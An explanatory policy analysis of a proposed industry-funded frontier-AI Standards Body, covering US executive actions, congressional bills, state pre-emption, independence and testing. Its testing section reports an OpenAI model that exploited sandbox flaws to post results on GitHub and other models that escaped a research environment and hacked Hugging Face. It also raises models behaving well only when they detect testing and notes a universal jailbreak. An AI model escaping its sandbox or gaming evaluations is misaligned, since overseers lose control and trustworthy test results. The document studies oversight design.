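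In August, officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation within the administration. The plan had stalled by the end of the month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The officials may not have settled who would supervise the new body. Bloomberg had named the SEC in July, but Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wrote in September that the Treasury wanted the body to report to a Treasury official.

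Trump himself showed little enthusiasm. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Gadinis quotes him. Two weeks later he met the heads of the leading companies and signed a voluntary accord with them called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google. The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and have a board committee at each company review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort.

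The accord shares some features with Hassabis's plan, such as outside scrutiny and a voluntary start, and its text allows that the steps may one day become law. But under the accord, each company's own auditor checks its controls, whereas Hassabis's plan would have a common body test the models. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more welcoming. In October, Londono (2026) described the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a self-regulation standard, though one that left questions unanswered.

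Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December, none of which has become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to the slowdown Hassabis wanted his body to coordinate, but compulsory.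 All three proposals rely on a government regulator, whereas Hassabis would use an organisation funded mostly by industry.

Hassabis's Standards Body does not appear to exist as of early December 2026, weeks before his year-end target. The order that might have created something like it stalled, the September accord did not set one up, and Congress has not passed a bill. CAISI does part of the job by testing models before release, with their makers' agreement, but it is a government office and cannot require anyone to take part.

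### State laws and pre-emption

A federal testing system would operate alongside the laws that California, New York and other states have already passed, unless Congress overrode them, a step known as pre-emption. Several attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have failed. The White House has instead tried to pressure states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and his administration considered using federal funding to discourage states from enforcing them, according to 高.

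Hassabis does not appear to have taken a public position on state AI laws or federal pre-emption. His essay of 14 July mentions neither, nor does Axios's account of his interview the same day. Two days later, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) wrote that he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted the United States to set the terms, "not a fragmented patchwork of states or rival national regimes", but that wording is Axios's. Hassabis did argue that the United States should take the first step towards international standards, which is compatible with wanting California to keep its law.

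Hassabis does not seem to have said more since his change of role in August. His reported remarks in Dublin in October and in support of Andy Burnham in December were about the security of AI agents, human oversight and adaptable standards, and did not address the American states.

Google has been much clearer. In a Fox News interview, Pichai complained that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and called for a national law instead of a confusing patchwork, according to IBTimes UK's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress*. Kent Walker has also proposed a two-part plan for the company. An independent body with industry support and federal supervision would verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models, while legislators would update existing laws to address children's safety, copyright and the effects on jobs.

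The first part of Walker's proposal resembles Hassabis's Standards Body, but Walker's audits are voluntary, while Hassabis wants the tests to become compulsory. The second part is application-based and covers topics that Hassabis's essay doesn't address. The similarities might mean that the two men worked together, or only that they work for the same company. Either way, they don't show that Hassabis shares Pichai's views on state law.

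Google's main rivals disagree about whether federal rules should override state AI laws. 高 reports that OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. The three proposals now in Congress are closer to Anthropic's view, since none would override stronger state laws.

Hassabis's plan could work with or without federal pre-emption of state law. A laboratory could give a model to the Standards Body for 30 days and still publish the safety framework that California requires. Pre-emption may matter more to the start-up with the medical chatbot. The plan would exempt its model from federal testing, but Duball reports that state legislators are concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions, so any new AI-specific rules for the company are most likely to come from the states.

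## Where Hassabis and his critics disagree

Hassabis's proposal won unusually wide support for a competitive industry, though some of it was non-committal. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reported a week after the essay appeared that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed the idea, as had Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "thoughtful". Elon Musk also called it "thoughtful" and said it was a good starting point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios.

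David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models. But this did not mean he supported compulsory testing. In August he attacked plans for any AI agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes his warning about "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan could produce the same queues.

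Most of these supporters lead companies that might have to submit models, and the plan they endorsed did not specify how a model could fail.

### Can a body paid for by the laboratories be independent?

Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable". According to *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of reactions to the essay, Gartner argues that a company has to put its shareholders first, so only an outside regulator can balance shareholders' interests against the public's.

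FINRA's record lends this some support. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. It labelled none in the first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that qualified, based on public records of complaints, regulatory problems and links to expelled firms. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises firms that litigate over securities, and another analyst might have counted fewer, but FINRA's total of zero does not depend on SLCG's method.

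Fines would be even less effective against AI companies. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to Kahn, so a fine of a few million dollars would barely affect it. Hassabis's compulsory stage has a much stronger penalty, since a model that failed could not enter the US market, but the Standards Body might not dare to use it. FINRA collects fees from thousands of brokerages, whereas a handful of laboratories would probably pay for most of the Standards Body, and losing one could greatly reduce its income.

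Supporters of the model reply that industry can fund a regulator without controlling it. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas, who proposed an AI version of FINRA three months before Hassabis did, wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three. Hassabis also told Axios he wanted an independent majority. Yet FINRA already has one, and its critics are unsatisfied. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy describe "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board loses sight of public priorities. They compare the proposed funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

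The chief information officer of Acceligence, whom 葉 cites, considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a better precedent than FINRA because self-regulation has a good chance of working when companies share a catastrophic risk. American power companies founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it sends teams to peer-review nuclear plants. An accident at one reactor can turn the public against all of them, so every operator has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. A serious AI accident might likewise turn the public against all the laboratories.

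But INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a permanent safety regulator that can shut a reactor down. The United States has no equivalent for AI, and the government had to improvise with export controls when it forced Anthropic to disable two models in June. The laboratories also compete for the same customers much more fiercely than most nuclear operators do, so they have more to lose by sharing safety lessons. INPO is therefore a much better argument for adding peer review to public regulation than for replacing regulation with it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) similarly argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

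Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that only non-industry money pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", and that AI companies fund shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access to their models together, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Thomas prefers a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would make the body less dependent on any single developer. The levy would help less than it seems, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest sellers of computing power and also develop AI models.

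An industry body can become more independent, as happened in accounting. According to Gadinis, professional bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards in 1973, and it remained "a club" for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of its new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. The change took 28 years and needed a regulator that could withhold recognition. Hassabis wanted his body running within months, so it would need the same protections in its founding rules. The clearest evidence of its independence would come later, if it delayed an important model from one of its main funders.

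### Should testing start as voluntary?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety research organisation LawZero, accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but says Hassabis gives no "clear and precise roadmap" from there to mandatory rules. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the standards. The third-party auditors in Hassabis's essay would instead help the body to assess models and design tests.

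Hassabis wants to show that the tests are "effective and robust" before anyone has to pass them. This is sensible, because a bad compulsory test could keep harmless models off the market and let dangerous ones through, and companies would soon learn how to satisfy it. Starting with voluntary tests also has a political advantage, since the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing system for AI. Kahn judged that a voluntary start might be the version most likely to win the administration's approval.

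Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once held a similar view about timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company feared early laws would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. It supported transparency rules instead, partly to gather evidence for better laws. By June 2026 he had decided that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. He and Hassabis both think evidence should come before binding regulation, but they disagree about whether there is enough of it yet.

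Voluntary testing has produced some useful results. Gadinis reports that Britain's AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a "universal jailbreak" and published the finding. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month with unreleased models from four laboratories. These cases show that companies will sometimes accept embarrassing results, but not what a company would do if a test threatened its most important launch of the year. Companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. Hassabis's own argument about the prisoner's dilemma suggests that such cooperation will weaken when companies have more to lose from it.

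Thomas suggests a stage between voluntary and compulsory testing. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government certain powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor an agreement between developers and protect it from competition law. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that met the agreed standards. Companies could still refuse to take part, but they would lose their federal customers.

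Bengio's demand and Hassabis's condition are compatible. A law could make the tests compulsory on a set date unless the supervising agency publicly reported that they did not work. Without a date, or at least a definition of "effective and robust", a laboratory that disliked the tests could always argue that they needed another year.

### Can the tests bear this weight?

The case for delay rests on the tests being weak, and Hassabis's critics largely agree with him that they are. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks become saturated as the best models all approach full marks. Evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate also describes a model as it was when tested, but its developer may later retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer without supervision.

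Hassabis's answer is to revise often and use held-out tests. Some researchers already keep part of a test secret. Kahn describes a benchmark of 70 text games whose rules a model has to work out. Its designers published 21 and kept the other 49 private. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved every game in the easiest group but only a fifth of those in the hardest, so the benchmark could still measure substantial progress.

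Frequent updates deal well with saturation, and secret questions make it harder to train a model to pass the test. Neither helps much if a model behaves well because it can tell that someone is testing it. Updates also make results harder to compare. If one company's model passes in March and a rival's fails a revised test in June, the rival will reasonably ask whether its model is more dangerous or failed only because the test had changed.

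Timing may be a more serious weakness. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that had received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a website for sharing code, but OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, an environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. According to Kahn, OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the new risks of such long-running agents. The same month, other OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

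OpenAI was still using these models internally, so a test in the last 30 days before public release could have come too late. Hassabis's essay covers review before release and serious vulnerabilities afterwards, but doesn't call for tests before a company uses a model internally. Thomas would require models used internally to pass safety evaluations too, and would have staff audit the whole process, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want access to internal systems. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and would describe early results as provisional.

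Process audits have a weakness too, because a company can follow every procedure and still build something dangerous. Direct tests examine the model itself, so a regulator would probably want both. During the voluntary period, the Standards Body could assess how far to trust the tests by recording what it expected each model to be able to do, then comparing those predictions with what users, attackers and researchers later managed to do with it. Frequent surprises would be a good reason not to let a pass mark decide a release, though they would hardly justify releasing models without checks.

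### Would the rules entrench large companies?

Critics often object that a complex certification process would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle it. Axios wrote that start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb", and that the rules might end up protecting the biggest companies. Sacks goes further and accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win regulation that only it could easily meet.

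Hassabis replies that non-frontier models would be exempt, which would keep most start-ups and universities out of the system. Amodei defends Anthropic's proposals similarly, saying that they often exempt companies with low revenue or modest training budgets, and that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier developers while helping smaller competitors. Thomas adds that taking part costs little compared with computing power at the frontier. These replies are fairly convincing for now, because Thomas's suggested threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cover only a handful of models on the market.

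These arguments become less convincing if the threshold stays fixed, because cheaper computing and better methods would bring more small companies into the system each year. A threshold that rose as the best models improved would spare those companies, but it would also exempt older models that were still dangerous. Even a fixed threshold for biological weapons alone would cover a small team whose model was weak in most areas but strong on pathogens, though the body probably should examine such a team.

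Who sets the threshold matters as much as its level. In Hassabis's essay, the Standards Body chooses and updates the benchmarks. Thomas would give this power to the supervising government agency, because the threshold determines which companies bear the costs and which can vote on the rules. A large laboratory might want a low threshold to burden its rivals, or a high one to exempt its own cheaper models. Thomas's arrangement looks better on this point, and Hassabis could adopt it without changing much else.

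The exemption also does not help a start-up that builds its product on someone else's frontier model. If a foreign developer published an open-weight model and refused to submit it, an American start-up using that model might have to prove it safe or stop using it. Thomas would make the company that deploys the model responsible for compliance, but suggests a public register of approved open-weight models, tested at public expense, so that each start-up does not have to repeat the tests. Whether Hassabis's system entrenched large companies would depend heavily on who paid for such tests and how long small developers waited for them.

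### Who should hold the power?

Amodei wants a government agency resembling the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

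So the two plans could use quite similar testers. They differ more over who makes the final decision, and when. Amodei would give the government, from the start, the power to stop a release, while Hassabis's plan would begin without that power and does not specify who would hold it later. OpenAI's proposal is weaker than Amodei's on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's suggested evaluator could not block a model's deployment.

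The administration has reportedly chosen the SEC to supervise an AI self-regulatory body. The SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing such organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical knowledge and security-clearance arrangements to judge a model's biological or hacking abilities. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, which already tests models. But Kahn reported in July that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic.

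Political control has been a stronger objection to a government agency since June, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president can now dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will; Gadinis names the Federal Reserve as the exception. An FAA for AI would therefore answer to the White House. Amodei asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but a president who could fire the agency's head could easily put pressure on it. For Thomas, the main advantage of a private body is that the president could not remove its board members.

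The same feature creates a constitutional problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation cannot make binding rules on its own. It may draft them, but a government agency has to approve them before they take effect, and some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to edit them. Leaving enforcement entirely to the private body would raise similar doubts. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor approve every rule, write its own if the body failed to act, and enforce the rules directly against companies.

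Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, argues that even this would not be enough. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how people who exercise real executive power must be appointed, often with the Senate's consent. FINRA's officials examine firms and enforce federal law without such appointments, so Morgan considers FINRA unconstitutional and thinks an AI version would have the same defect. The foundation made this argument in July in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, but FINRA continues to operate.

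Morgan's objection has little force during the voluntary stage, when the Standards Body would only advise companies that asked for it, but it would matter once the body could keep a model off the market. If the courts accepted the objection, Congress could still let a private organisation run the tests and have a properly appointed official decide whether to block a release. Hassabis's plan would then be close to the version of Amodei's that uses private testers, and the final decision would return to someone the president can dismiss.
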